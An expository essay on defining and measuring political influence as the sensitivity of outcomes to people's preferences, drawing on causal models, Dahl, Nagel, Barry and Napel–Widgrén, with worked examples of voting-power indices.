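# Influence as the sensitivity of outcomes to changes in people's preferences

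## Influence as a causal question: the basic terms

Political scientists, philosophers and economists define influence in several ways. Under one causal definition, a person's or group's influence over an outcome is how much the outcome would change if their preferences changed. A landlord has influence over the colour of a stairwell if it would have been blue had she wanted blue. A tenant who likes its current green has no influence over the colour if the landlord would have chosen green whatever the tenant wanted.

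The definition comes from the study of political power. The political theorist Abizadeh counts Herbert Simon, Robert Dahl, James March and Jack Nagel among those who hold that power implies causation. The economists Napel and Widgrén gave the idea a mathematical form in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004). They write mostly about power, but one of the things they propose to measure is influence in this sense, the sensitivity of an outcome to a person's preferences. Sensitivity here is how much the outcome changes per unit of change in the preference.

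They also offer an everyday example of someone who gets what he wants without influencing anything. A group of boys decides each day how to spend the afternoon. Their leader proposes an activity, and a simple majority has to accept it. The leader's little brother may come along, but he has no say. Because the brothers have similar tastes, the chosen activity tends to be closer to what the little brother wants than to what the voting boys want. Suppose the group goes to see a film and the little brother is delighted. If he had wanted football, the group would still have gone to the film. He had success and what the political theorist Brian Barry called luck, according to *power and luck* (2012), but he had no influence.

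### Preferences, ideal points and outcomes

A preference is a person's comparison of two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) writes it as "Agent A prefers X to Y", which distinguishes it from the impersonal judgement that X is better than Y. A person's preferences over several options form a ranking if the person can compare any two of the options and the comparisons are consistent. For example, someone who prefers film to football and football to swimming must also prefer film to swimming.

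A preference is also different from a choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preferences by what people choose, without reference to the mind, but most economists did not follow him. The distinction matters for influence because the little brother can change his mind about football without doing anything, and a voter can change her mind and still vote as before.

When the options lie along a scale, a single number can often represent a person's whole ranking of them. For example, if a town is setting a speed limit, a resident who likes 30 km/h best has an ideal point of 30. If she likes other limits less the further they are from 30, her ideal point determines her whole ranking. She prefers 40 to 50, and is indifferent between 20 and 40. A change in her preference can then be measured by how far her ideal point moves, which is 5 km/h if it moves from 30 to 35.

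The outcome is whatever the decision settles. It may be a point on a scale, like the speed limit, or a yes or no. Influence on a scale can come in degrees, since a change of preference may move the limit by one kilometre per hour or by ten. If the outcome is yes or no, the change either flips it or leaves it unchanged.

### Structural causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

To work out what would happen under a different preference, one needs an account of what depends on what. A structural causal model is such an account: a set of equations, each giving the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

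- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the gas connection, the igniter and the meat each take the value 0 or 1. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat. Each equation has a direction. The flame cooks the meat but the meat does not affect the flame, even though algebra would allow the last equation to be solved for either.

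An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside the model and cuts its links to its usual causes. To intervene on the flame, we replace the second equation with Flame = 1. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because it is upstream of the flame. Randomised drug trials aim to do the same thing. A coin toss decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance, which normally affect who takes it, no longer do.

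According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a change to a variable qualifies only if it is "surgical", meaning that it affects the outcome only through that variable. Giving patients a useless drug fails this condition if doing so sets off a placebo effect. An advertising campaign used to change public opinion would also fail it if ministers saw the same advertisements and changed their policy in response to them rather than to public opinion.

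A counterfactual is a conditional about a hypothetical case. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) is "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." To judge such a sentence with a structural causal model, we make the "if" part true by an intervention, solve the equations again, and check whether the rest holds. In the grill example, "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare" is true, but "if the meat had been rare, the flame would have been low" is not, because that would require reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause, which philosophers call backtracking.

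Counterfactuals about a particular case also depend on what happened in it. Suppose a patient did not recover from a disease and her doctor wonders whether she would have recovered with a certain drug. The average result of a trial is not enough to answer this. The patient's continued illness is some evidence that she did not take the drug and some evidence that her immune system is weak, and the doctor has to consider both. Assessing influence over an actual decision requires the same kind of reasoning. We keep the people and the procedure as they were, change one preference, and work out what would have followed. Napel and Widgrén call the result the shadow outcome and measure influence by comparing it with the actual outcome.

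### Why correlation is not enough

Outcomes can correlate with preferences because a third factor affects both, so checking for a correlation can't replace the model, though it would be much easier. For example, a barometer's reading falls before a storm because low atmospheric pressure both lowers the reading and brings the storm, but pushing the needle down won't cause a storm.

Preferences and policies can share causes in the same way. Imagine a news source whose coverage, M, affects both what the public wants, P, and what the government does, X. Let N stand for everything else that affects public opinion, and let the equations be

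P = M + N

X = 0.2P + 0.6M + noise

where M and N are independent of each other, each with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and the noise is independent of both. The public has some influence here: an intervention that raises P by one unit raises X by 0.2.

An analyst who fits a straight line to records of P and X gets a slope equal to the covariance of X and P (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of P. The variance of P is 1 + 1 = 2. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X = 0.8M + 0.2N + noise, so the covariance is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The slope is therefore 0.5, two and a half times the true effect.

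The extra 0.3 comes from the news source. Half of the variation in P is due to M, so when the analyst sees P one unit higher, M is on average half a unit higher, which adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the policy. An intervention on P does not change M, so it does not add this 0.3.

With other weights in the second equation, the gap can take any size and either sign:

| Weight of P | Weight of M | Slope of X on P | Effect of raising P by one unit |
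|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the public is in the little brother's position because policy tends to match its preferences but would have been the same whatever it wanted. In the third row, officials react against the news source, so a public with real influence appears to have none.

Measuring M and controlling for it works in the first row, where a regression of X on both P and M recovers the 0.2, but only because N affects policy solely through public opinion. Suppose instead that N is workplace talk that officials hear for themselves, and that they ignore public opinion. The second equation is then X = 0.8M + 0.2N + noise. All the data on M, P and X would be the same as before, and the regression would again show 0.2, but an intervention on P would now have no effect on X. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry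 on manipulability illustrates the general point with a similar pair of equation systems, which imply the same correlations but different effects of intervention.

This problem affects current research on democracy, where political scientists commonly measure a government's responsiveness by the slope of policy on public preferences. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, examined what such slopes can reveal about rich and poor. He used the political scientist Martin Gilens's data on 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002, which include support for each change among Americans at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. Support at the 10th and 90th percentiles correlates at 0.84.

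Enns then simulated data with the same features, so that he knew which preferences drove policy, and looked at proposals on which the two groups differed by more than ten percentage points. When policy followed only the 90th percentile, the slopes for the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.31 and 0.32. When it followed only the 10th, both were 0.31. When the two groups had equal weight, the slopes were 0.30 and 0.34. Because three different distributions of influence produced almost the same slopes, Enns concluded that researchers cannot tell from data of this kind which group's preferences policy follows.

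To make the equal-weight simulation match the real data, Enns added a term that makes a proposal more likely to pass whenever the affluent support it more than the low-income group does. He leaves open what the term represents, and it may reflect interest groups or the views of politicians. But if it results from the preferences of the affluent, changing those preferences would affect policy through this term as well, and the two groups would not have equal influence.

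### What the definition leaves open

Even with the right model, the question "how far would the outcome change if their preferences changed?" is not yet definite. It assumes that preferences can be set from outside, which is open to dispute, and it leaves four details unspecified.

Influence depends on whose preferences change, and a group's influence need not be the sum of its members' influence. If all ten members of a committee vote for a proposal that needs six votes, no single member could have stopped it by changing her mind, but the ten together could have.

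Measured influence can depend on which change in preference is considered. The resident who wants a limit of 30 might have wanted 31, or 50, or 20. Napel and Widgrén allow for both slight shifts and any conceivable change of preference. A committee member at one end of the range may not affect the outcome by shifting a little, but may change it a good deal by crossing to the other side.

The effect of one variable depends on the values of the others. On the grill, turning up the knob raises the flame only if someone presses the igniter. Often it is also unclear which of the other variables to hold fixed. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined Caesar in command during the Korean War. Someone who holds Caesar's ruthlessness fixed will say that he would have used the atom bomb, while someone who holds his weaponry fixed will say that he would have used catapults. The same difficulty arises in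 asking what would have happened if a mayor had wanted a tram line. With the councillors' votes unchanged, the line would have failed, but if the councillors could respond to what the mayor wanted, some of them might have voted for it.

Estimates of influence depend on the period over which outcomes are measured. Gilens counted a proposal as adopted if it became law within four years of the survey, so a shift in opinion that changed the law in the fifth year would count as having no effect.

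## Power as the effect of preferences on outcomes

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. In one of his examples, a man on a street corner silently commands all the drivers to keep to the right, and they do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. In another, a policeman at a junction has power over the drivers because he gets them to turn when they would have gone straight on.

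To measure the amount of power, he compared two probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that B does something if A acts in a certain way, and p₂ the chance that B does it if A does not. The amount of power is

M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose the US Senate votes to raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for this on television and 0.1 if he does not. His power over the Senate in this matter, by this means, is the difference, M, which is 0.3. Dahl also imagined a student, Jones, who has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is 0. A threat to fail him raises it to 0.99, so M is 0.98. M can also be negative, for example if a father tells his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the boy goes swimming when he would otherwise have stayed home.

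Dahl avoided calling this causation because he thought that would bring in unsolved philosophical problems. He required only that A act before B responds, that some connection exist between them, and that the two probabilities differ. These conditions are too weak. Suppose the president appeals for a tax rise only when his party's leaders tell him that the Senate is already leaning towards one. The Senate might then raise taxes after 40% of his appeals and only 10% of the time otherwise, even if the appeals made no difference.

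Dahl ran into a related difficulty when he, James March and a third colleague ranked 34 senators by influence, using votes from 1946 to 1954. For each senator, they compared how often the Senate passed measures he voted for with how often it passed measures he voted against. But a senator who took no position beforehand, guessed which way the majority would go and voted with it would rank first. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon. He thought the clear remedy in principle was to count the chameleon as doing nothing, but no one could tell from the voting records who the chameleons were.

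### Simon, March and the conflict between definitions

Herbert Simon held that A has power over B when A's behaviour causes B's behaviour, using the word "cause", which Dahl avoided. He analysed causation with sets of equations in which some variables determine others and not the reverse, an approach related to the later structural causal model. In one of his examples, poor weather reduces the wheat crop and the small crop raises the price.

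*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) quotes March's comparison that influence explains decisions as force explains motion. In March's definition, a person's influence depends on how far their choice narrows the possible outcomes. Suppose an editor and a reporter each either back a story or drop it, and the newspaper prints the story if and only if the editor backs it. The editor's choice leaves only one possible outcome, whereas the reporter's leaves both, so the editor has more influence.

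These definitions can give incompatible answers. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared Dahl's and March's with three others:

- Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik considered every order in which voters might join a coalition, and measured a voter's power by the share of orders in which that voter turns it into a winning one.
- The psychologist Dorwin Cartwright measured the strongest force that one person can bring to bear on another, less the other's resistance.
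- The sociologist Georg Karlsson measured how far one person can raise or lower another's reward.

Riker then imagined three people who have equal chances of affecting an outcome and no way of affecting one another. Shapley and Shubik's measure gives each of them a third of the power, and March's ranks them as equals. Under the other three definitions, none of them has any power, because those definitions measure power over people, whereas the first two measure power over outcomes.

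Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of causation. One treats a cause as a recipe for producing the effect. On this view, heat causes iron to glow because we can make iron glow by heating it. The other treats a cause as a necessary and sufficient condition, a full statement of what produces the effect. Riker preferred the second for science, objecting that a recipe takes for granted everything except the variable being manipulated. For example, "restricting supply raises the price" assumes that demand stays the same.

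The preference-based definition of influence draws on both camps. Like Shapley and Shubik's definition, it concerns outcomes, but its idea of causation is closer to a recipe because we ask what would happen if a preference were set to a different value. A structural causal model largely answers Riker's objection because its equations represent demand, and anything else that matters, separately.

### Why Nagel chose preferences

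Dahl's conditions require the powerful person to act. *Some questions about the concept of power* (Nagel, 1968) argued that they therefore leave out influence through anticipated reactions, as when a minister drops a bill because she expects the president to veto it. They also leave out influence through the manipulation of information.

In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), Nagel replaced behaviour with preferences in the definition of power. He defined a power relation, actual or potential, as an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself.

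By this definition, the president had power over the minister's bill, since she would have gone ahead if the president had liked it. The chameleon had no power over the result, even though his vote matched it. If he had wanted something different, he would still have voted with the majority, and the result would have been the same.

A measure of power based on behaviour can also count accidental effects. Suppose a cyclist drops a box of nails in the road without noticing, and drivers who would have gone on have to stop. Dahl says that his measure does not depend on intent, so by that measure the cyclist has considerable power over the drivers. On Nagel's definition she has none in this episode, because the nails would have fallen whatever she wanted the traffic to do.

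The word "potential" covers preferences that have not yet made a difference. A president who likes every bill that reaches him vetoes nothing, and the laws are the same as if he had no veto. But if he had disliked one of the bills, it would have failed. Dür, who studies lobbying, quotes the definition without this word, but he treats the definition as another way of describing an actor's ability to shape decisions in line with her preferences, which includes the potential cases.

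### Success, luck and decisiveness

Brian Barry's 1980 article "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" separates influence from success. As Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund explain in *Power and Luck*, Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. Their sum is your probability of success if you try.

In a committee of three, a proposal needs two votes to pass. Ana wants it to pass. It needs both of her colleagues' votes if she stays at home, but only one of them if she votes for it. Her colleagues decide independently of each other, and the table shows what happens as their support varies.

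| Chance that each colleague votes yes | Ana's luck | Ana's decisiveness | Ana's success if she votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Ana gets her way 99% of the time with friendly colleagues and 19% of the time with hostile ones, but her vote adds 18 percentage points in both cases. In this example, the probability that her vote is decisive is also the probability that her preference affects the result. If she had opposed the proposal, she would have voted against it, which has the same effect as staying at home.

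Power, as Barry uses the word, is more stable. A person has more of it when she is decisive against a wider range of unfavourable preferences among other people. Ana has one vote out of three in every row, so her power is the same throughout. Influence over a particular decision varies with what the others want, so it is closer to what Barry calls decisiveness than to what he calls power.

The political theorist Keith Dowding also wanted a measure of power that stays the same when other people change their minds. He defined power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in other people's preferences. Read literally, this definition counts luck as power. If all combinations of votes are equally likely, a bystander with no vote who wants the committee of three to pass a proposal will get her way half the time. Napel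 and Widgrén similarly object that an earlier power index, which averaged the distance between outcomes and a player's ideal point, generally still measures success rather than power.

Success and influence are connected in another way, however. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, study procedures in which nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. They define a person's menu as the set of outcomes she could bring about by reporting different preferences, given what everyone else reports. They prove that, as long as any outcome might be her favourite, one procedure serves her at least as well as another in every case if and only if her menu under the first always includes everything on her menu under the second.

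These procedures always give her the best item on her menu, so adding items cannot hurt her. Conversely, suppose that in some case her menu under the second procedure has an item that is missing under the first. If that item were her favourite, she would get it under the second procedure and something worse under the first. So a person without any influence can be satisfied today, like the little brother at the cinema, but she cannot count on being satisfied whatever she might come to want.

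### Lasting good luck

Luck in Barry's sense need not be due to chance. If Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico will more often benefit from what the United States does, and in Barry's view this makes it luckier but no more powerful. Dowding extended the idea to whole classes of people. He called capitalists "systematically lucky" because governments that face elections every few years avoid moving towards socialism, so capitalists often get what they want without having to act.

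Lukes and Haglund reply that a decades-long match between interests and outcomes needs an explanation, and that "luck" does not provide one. Businesses constrain politicians simply by deciding where to invest, because a government's chances of re-election depend on the economy. Lukes and Haglund also note that income distribution and welfare provision differ substantially between Scandinavia and other capitalist countries, which they take as evidence that political choices shape how much power capitalists have.

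The test of changed preferences can decide part of this dispute. Suppose a government keeps company taxes low, as investors want, although no investor has ever lobbied for it. Now suppose investors came to prefer higher taxes and better railways. If the government would change its policy for fear of losing their investment, investors have influence even though they have never lobbied. If it would keep taxes low anyway because voters insist on it, investors are in the little brother's position. We therefore can't tell whether investors have influence just from their inaction or from the fact that they keep benefiting. However, applying the test to this year's tax decision would not show whether investors' past power helped to create the institutions that favour them now, which Lukes and Haglund also care about.

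### Congruence and influence in research

Political scientists who study inequality make a similar distinction. Congruence is the match between what people want and what the government does, and influence is the effect of what people want on what the government does. Suppose a government always does what its richest citizens want, and that poor citizens agree with them on 80 of 100 proposals. Policy then matches the wishes of the poor 80% of the time, though they have no influence. If the two groups agreed on everything, congruence would be perfect for both, and we couldn't use it to tell which group the government was following.

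In Martin Gilens's records of proposed US policy changes, rich and poor people differ only modestly in how often they get the policies they want, but his estimates of their influence differ greatly. Gilens and Benjamin Page call this "democracy by coincidence", in which ordinary citizens get what they want because they happen to agree with the people who decide. The estimates of influence are open to doubt, because politicians may have wanted the same policies as the rich for their own reasons.

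An actor can also have influence without success. Dür points out that a lobby may fail to move a decision in its direction and still prevent something worse. Say an environmental group wants an emissions limit of 80 units and industry wants 120. The limit stays at 100, but it would have risen to 115 if the group had not cared. A researcher who measured only the distance between the limit and the group's ideal point would record a 20-unit failure and miss the group's 15-unit effect.

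Measuring congruence is hard because a researcher has to put preferences and policies on a common scale. Measuring influence does not require a common scale. The researcher needs to know how policies vary with preferences and to show that the relation is causal.

### The objection that power is an ability

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the philosopher Peter Morriss argued that causal theories confuse power with its exercise. A woman who speaks French keeps that ability while she is asleep. Her ability is not an event and does not cause anything, and Morriss held that power is this kind of ability. The philosopher Matthew Braham and the economist Manfred Holler further concluded that a measure of power should ignore preferences, since what people can do does not depend on what they want.

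Nagel's word "potential" already answers part of this, and Riker had said much the same in 1964: "Power is potential cause." Someone's influence depends on what would happen if she wanted something else, so she can have a great deal of influence while nothing is happening. Guzzini (2017), in *Power and cause*, criticises behaviourist accounts of power partly because power can be latent, and a counterfactual definition allows for that.

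Napel and Widgrén reply, in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, that we need preferences to work out which outcomes a person can bring about when everyone else is pursuing their own aims. If both of Ana's colleagues are firmly against her proposal, she can't get it passed, even though she has as many votes as each of them. Morriss himself distinguishes an ability from ableness, which is what a person can do in her actual circumstances, and influence over a particular decision resembles ableness.

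Ability and influence can still differ. A shareholder might be able to block a merger by returning a form, but never open her post. She would not return the form even if she hated the merger, so changing her preference would not affect the outcome. She therefore has the ability to block the merger but no influence over it. Ability is the better concept for identifying who could have stopped the merger, while influence is better for determining whether it depended on what she wanted.

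### Effects that nobody intended

A person's preferences can also affect an outcome in ways that the person neither intends nor knows about, and this may not seem like power. Barry's definition excludes some of these effects because it counts only changes in the direction the person desires. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* ties power to what agents can determine voluntarily.

Lukes and Haglund think that such requirements exclude too much. They suggest that investors exercise power when their decisions put people they have never heard of out of work. Nagel's definition handles this case reasonably, because it concerns preferences about the outcome, here the jobs. An investor who has never thought about the jobs has no preference about them, but if she had wanted to save them, she might have left her money where it was. Her influence over the jobs lies in that possibility,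 even though she did not intend the losses.

A harder case is a preference that makes its own satisfaction less likely. Suppose a film star loves a certain beach because it is empty, and when people learn this, crowds arrive. If she had not cared for empty beaches, this one would have stayed empty. The outcome is sensitive to her preference, but it changes in the opposite direction from what she wants, and most people would hesitate to call that power.

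Dahl's example of the disobedient son suggests a partial solution. Riker observed that a father who expects defiance can get the lawn mown by ordering the boy not to mow it. The son still does the opposite of what he is told, but the father's preference now leads to the outcome he wants. The film star could similarly praise a different beach. If she does not know what effect her fame has, or cannot hide her tastes, her preference still affects the beach, but she cannot control how. The causal definition counts this as influence with a negative sign, but it is not power on Barry's or Gilabert's account.

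## Measuring how far the outcome moves with one person's preference

Napel and Widgrén express influence as a number with a size and a sign. They describe a decision by the participants' ideal points and by a procedure, which lays down who may make proposals, in what order people act and how many votes a proposal needs. Everyone pursues her own aims and expects the others to do the same. The result is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only her own. If each combination of ideal points leads to a single equilibrium outcome, that outcome is a function of the ideal points:

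x*(λ₁, λ₂, …, λₙ)

Here λ₁ is the first person's ideal point, λ₂ the second's, and so on for all n people. A person's power in a given case is the derivative of x* with respect to her own ideal point:

Dᵢ = ∂x* / ∂λᵢ

Dᵢ measures how sensitive the outcome is to a very slight shift in person i's ideal point, with everyone else's fixed. If Dᵢ is 0, the shift has no effect. If it is 1, the outcome moves as far as her ideal point does, and in the same direction. If it is negative, the outcome moves in the opposite direction.

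Another version of the measure changes a person's action while keeping her preferences the same. If she is already doing what suits her best, she would have to make a mistake to act differently. The definition of influence instead requires that she want something else and pursue it sensibly, as she does in the version for preferences.

We often want to know how much influence a procedure gives someone before we know what anyone wants. In that case, Napel and Widgrén take the expected value of Dᵢ, which is its average over all possible combinations of ideal points, weighted by probability. We can base the probabilities on what we know about the people, which helps to predict how a real council will decide. We can also leave this information out, which makes sense when we are asking whether a constitution distributes votes fairly.

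### Three voters under majority rule

Suppose three residents choose a speed limit by majority vote, and each of them may propose one. Two have ideal points of 30 and 50 km/h. The outcome is the median, the middle of the three ideal points, because any lower limit would lose to it by two votes to one, and so would any higher limit. The outcome therefore depends on the third resident's ideal point, λ, as follows:

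| Her ideal point | Speed limit | Her sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Between 30 and 50 | λ | 1 |
| Above 50 | 50 | 0 |

If she wants 40, the limit is 40, and it would be 41 if she wanted 41. If she wants 60, the limit is 50, and it would still be 50 if she wanted 59. At exactly 30 or 50 the derivative does not exist, because a shift in one direction moves the limit and a shift in the other does not.

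If we don't know any of the ideal points, and they come independently from the same continuous distribution, each resident is equally likely to be in the middle and so has an expected sensitivity of 1/3.

### An agenda setter and five voters

In Napel and Widgrén's second example, the possible policies run from 0 to 1 and the existing policy is 0. An agenda setter with ideal point σ makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to a council of five voters. If at least four accept, the proposal becomes policy. Otherwise the policy stays at 0.

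A voter with ideal point λ accepts a proposal x if it is at least as close to λ as 0 is, which means that x can be at most 2λ. The setter needs four votes and can do without the voter who is hardest to persuade, the one with the lowest ideal point. The next hardest has the second-lowest, which we write as λ₍₂₎. A proposal passes if she accepts it, so the highest one that can pass is 2λ₍₂₎. The setter proposes σ if it can pass and 2λ₍₂₎ if it cannot. The outcome is

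x* = the smaller of σ and 2λ₍₂₎

For example, if the voters' ideal points are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the setter wants 0.6, the outcome is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The outcome would be the same if the setter wanted 0.65, so the setter's sensitivity is 0. If the voter at 0.2 moved to 0.21, the outcome would rise to 0.42, so her sensitivity is 2. The other four voters have a sensitivity of 0. The voter at 0.2 gains nothing from the decision despite her influence, because the new policy is as far from her ideal point as the old one was.

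To find the expected sensitivities, Napel and Widgrén assume that all six ideal points are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The council restricts the setter when λ₍₂₎ is below σ/2, that is, when at least two of the five voters are below σ/2. The probability that at least two are below some point y is

F(y) = 1 − (1 − y)⁵ − 5y(1 − y)⁴

where the second term is the probability that no voter is below y and the third the probability that exactly one is. Averaging F(σ/2) over all values of σ from 0 to 1 gives 0.375. So the council restricts the setter 37.5% of the time, and the setter gets σ the other 62.5% of the time. Each voter has a one-in-five chance of being the second-lowest, so her ideal point matters with probability 0.375/5 = 0.075.

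| | Chance that the ideal point matters | Sensitivity when it does | Expected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setter | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Each voter | 0.075 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Council as a whole | 0.375 | 2 | 0.75 |

The setter has more than four times as much influence as any one voter, but slightly less than the whole council. For the last row, Napel and Widgrén treat the council as one player with ideal point λ₍₂₎, assuming its members agree on a position beforehand. We get the same 0.75 by shifting all five voters' ideal points by the same small amount. The figures are not shares of a fixed total, so they need not add up to 1.

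They also depend heavily on the assumed distribution. If all five voters had ideal points above 0.5, they would accept any proposal up to 1, and the setter would always get σ. Under the same rules, the setter's sensitivity would then be 1 and every voter's would be 0.

The figures also don't reflect how much anyone cares about the outcome. A governor may have complete control over a pardon that matters enormously to the prisoner and perhaps not at all to the governor. For such cases, Napel and Widgrén suggest measuring the change in each person's utility, or satisfaction, instead of the change in the outcome. Each person's power is then a list of numbers, one for every person the decision may affect.

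### Yes-or-no votes

Older measures of voting power deal with proposals that either pass or fail. They start from coalitions, which are sets of people who vote yes. A coalition wins if it is large enough to pass the proposal. A member has a swing if the coalition wins with her and loses without her.

*The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player* (Widgrén and Napel, 2002) uses the example of a federal government, A, that needs the approval of at least one of two provinces, B and C, to pass a law. The winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC.

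The Penrose–Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf devised separately, is the share of the coalitions containing a person in which she has a swing:

βᵢ = (number of i's swings) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The federal government belongs to four coalitions (A, AB, AC and ABC) and has a swing in all but the first, so its index is 3/4. Province B belongs to B, AB, BC and ABC and has a swing only in AB, so its index is 1/4. Province C's index is also 1/4, since its only swing is in AC.

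The Shapley–Shubik index takes account of the order in which people join. If a person has a swing in a coalition of s people, the share of orders in which she completes that coalition is

(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!

and her index is the sum of these shares over all her swings. (The exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to the one given, so 3! is 6.) With three players there are six orders. B completes the winning coalition in the order ABC, C does so in ACB, and A does so in the other four. The indices are 2/3 for A and 1/6 for each province.

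Both indices are special cases of expected sensitivity. Suppose a player's ideal point is 1 if she wants the law and 0 if she does not, and everyone votes accordingly. Her ideal point can't shift by a small amount, so we replace the derivative with the difference between the outcome if she wants the law and the outcome if she does not, holding the others' preferences fixed. This difference is 1 if she is pivotal and 0 if she isn't, so its expected value is the probability that she is pivotal.

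That probability depends on what we assume about the other players. If each player wants the law with probability 1/2, independently of the rest, we get the Penrose–Banzhaf index. For the Shapley–Shubik index, we draw a number p at random between 0 and 1, then let each player want the law with probability p. The probability that a particular set of s − 1 other players wants the law and the remaining n − s do not is then the average of pˢ⁻¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ over p, which equals the factorial expression above.

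In the example, the federal government is pivotal unless both provinces oppose the law. Under the first assumption, both oppose it with probability 1/4, so the federal government is pivotal with probability 3/4. Under the second, the probability that both oppose it is the average of (1 − p)², which is 1/3, so the federal government is pivotal with probability 2/3. The provinces are more likely to agree under the second assumption because some laws are popular everywhere and others nowhere.

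The Penrose–Banzhaf assumption suits questions of constitutional design. *Strategic Power Revisited* (Napel and Widgrén, 2002) reports one of its best-known implications: each country's index in the Council of Ministers must be proportional to the square root of its population for every EU citizen to have the same chance of indirectly casting the decisive vote.

Widgrén and Napel think that both indices give B and C too much power. Suppose a winning coalition has $100 to divide. The federal government, A, can offer B almost nothing, and B has to accept because A could turn to C instead. On this view, neither province has any power. But Machover, in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, distinguishes influence over an outcome from an expected share in a payoff, and here the two can differ. In a vote on a fixed law, B's preference decides the outcome whenever A is in favour and C is against.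 In the bargaining over the $100, B gets almost nothing whatever it prefers. B can have influence in the vote and none in the bargaining without contradiction, because these are different procedures with different outcomes.

Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, extend the Penrose–Banzhaf index to choices among three or more options, such as candidates for a job. They assume that all combinations of rankings are equally likely, replace one person's ranking with a different one at random, and compute the probability that the winner changes. Even a dictator would score less than 1, because some of the new rankings leave her favourite in first place. With three candidates, one of the five other rankings does this, so a dictator changes the winner with probability 4/5. Kurz and his colleagues therefore divide every score by the dictator's, which gives a dictator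 a score of 1.

Influence then depends on the voting method as well as on the number of votes. Take three groups that have 6, 5 and 3 votes and must choose among three candidates. If the candidates face one another in pairs and the one with the most victories wins, the groups have equal influence, because any two of them form a majority. If the candidate with the most first places wins, the largest group gets its favourite whenever the other two disagree, which happens two thirds of the time, so its index is 2/3. A smaller group can change the result only when the other two disagree, and only by joining or leaving the other small group. Its index is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

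### Why average closeness measures success

In 1999 Bernard Steunenberg and two co-authors proposed an index based on how close outcomes come to what a player wants. They work out the equilibrium outcome for many combinations of ideal points and existing policies, and average its distance from the player's ideal point. Call this average Δᵢ. They compare it with Δ_d, the average distance for a dummy, who has no say and whose ideal point varies over the same range. The index is

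Ψᵢ = (Δ_d − Δᵢ) / Δ_d

A player who always gets exactly what she wants scores 1, and one who does no better than the dummy scores 0.

The little brother in the group of boys scores higher on this index than the boys who vote, because the chosen activity is on average closer to his favourite than to theirs. The authors hoped that averaging over many cases would remove the effect of luck, but it doesn't here because the little brother is lucky on most afternoons. His sensitivity, however, is 0 every afternoon, so his average sensitivity is also 0.

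*Strategic Power Revisited* has a numerical example of the same problem. Three voters choose among −1, 0 and 1 by simple majority, and the existing policy is 0. The first voter always wants 0. Each of the others is equally likely to want any of the three options. The policy changes only if both of them want −1 or both want 1, which happens in two of the nine cases. The average distance from the outcome is 2/9 for the first voter and 4/9 for each of the others, so the first voter has the highest index. If we take away her vote and require the other two to agree on any change, the outcome stays the same in all nine cases. She has lost all her influence, but her index is unchanged because it depends only on her distance from the outcomes that occur.

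Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, reply that these examples build luck into the assumptions, because the brothers' tastes are correlated and the first voter always wants the existing policy. They say that to measure power before anything is known about the players, we should treat all ideal points and the existing policy as independent and uniformly distributed, so that luck averages out.

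There is something to this. Consider a yes-or-no vote in which each person independently wants either result with probability 1/2. With probability β, a given voter is pivotal and gets her way. Otherwise the result does not depend on her, and she gets her way half the time by luck. Her probability of success is

β + (1 − β)/2 = 1/2 + β/2

so the voters with the most influence also have the most success. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover proved a similar result for Steunenberg's index. If R is a voter's average distance from whichever of the two possible policies is further from her, and r her average distance from the nearer one, then under their symmetry and independence assumptions

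Ψᵢ = βᵢ (R − r) / (R + r)

The index is then the Penrose–Banzhaf index times a constant. However, this result applies only to proposals that arise at random, and the index was devised to handle strategic proposals, made by an agenda setter who considers what will pass. Preferences in real councils are also usually correlated. Steunenberg's index then mixes influence with luck, but we can still calculate expected sensitivity.

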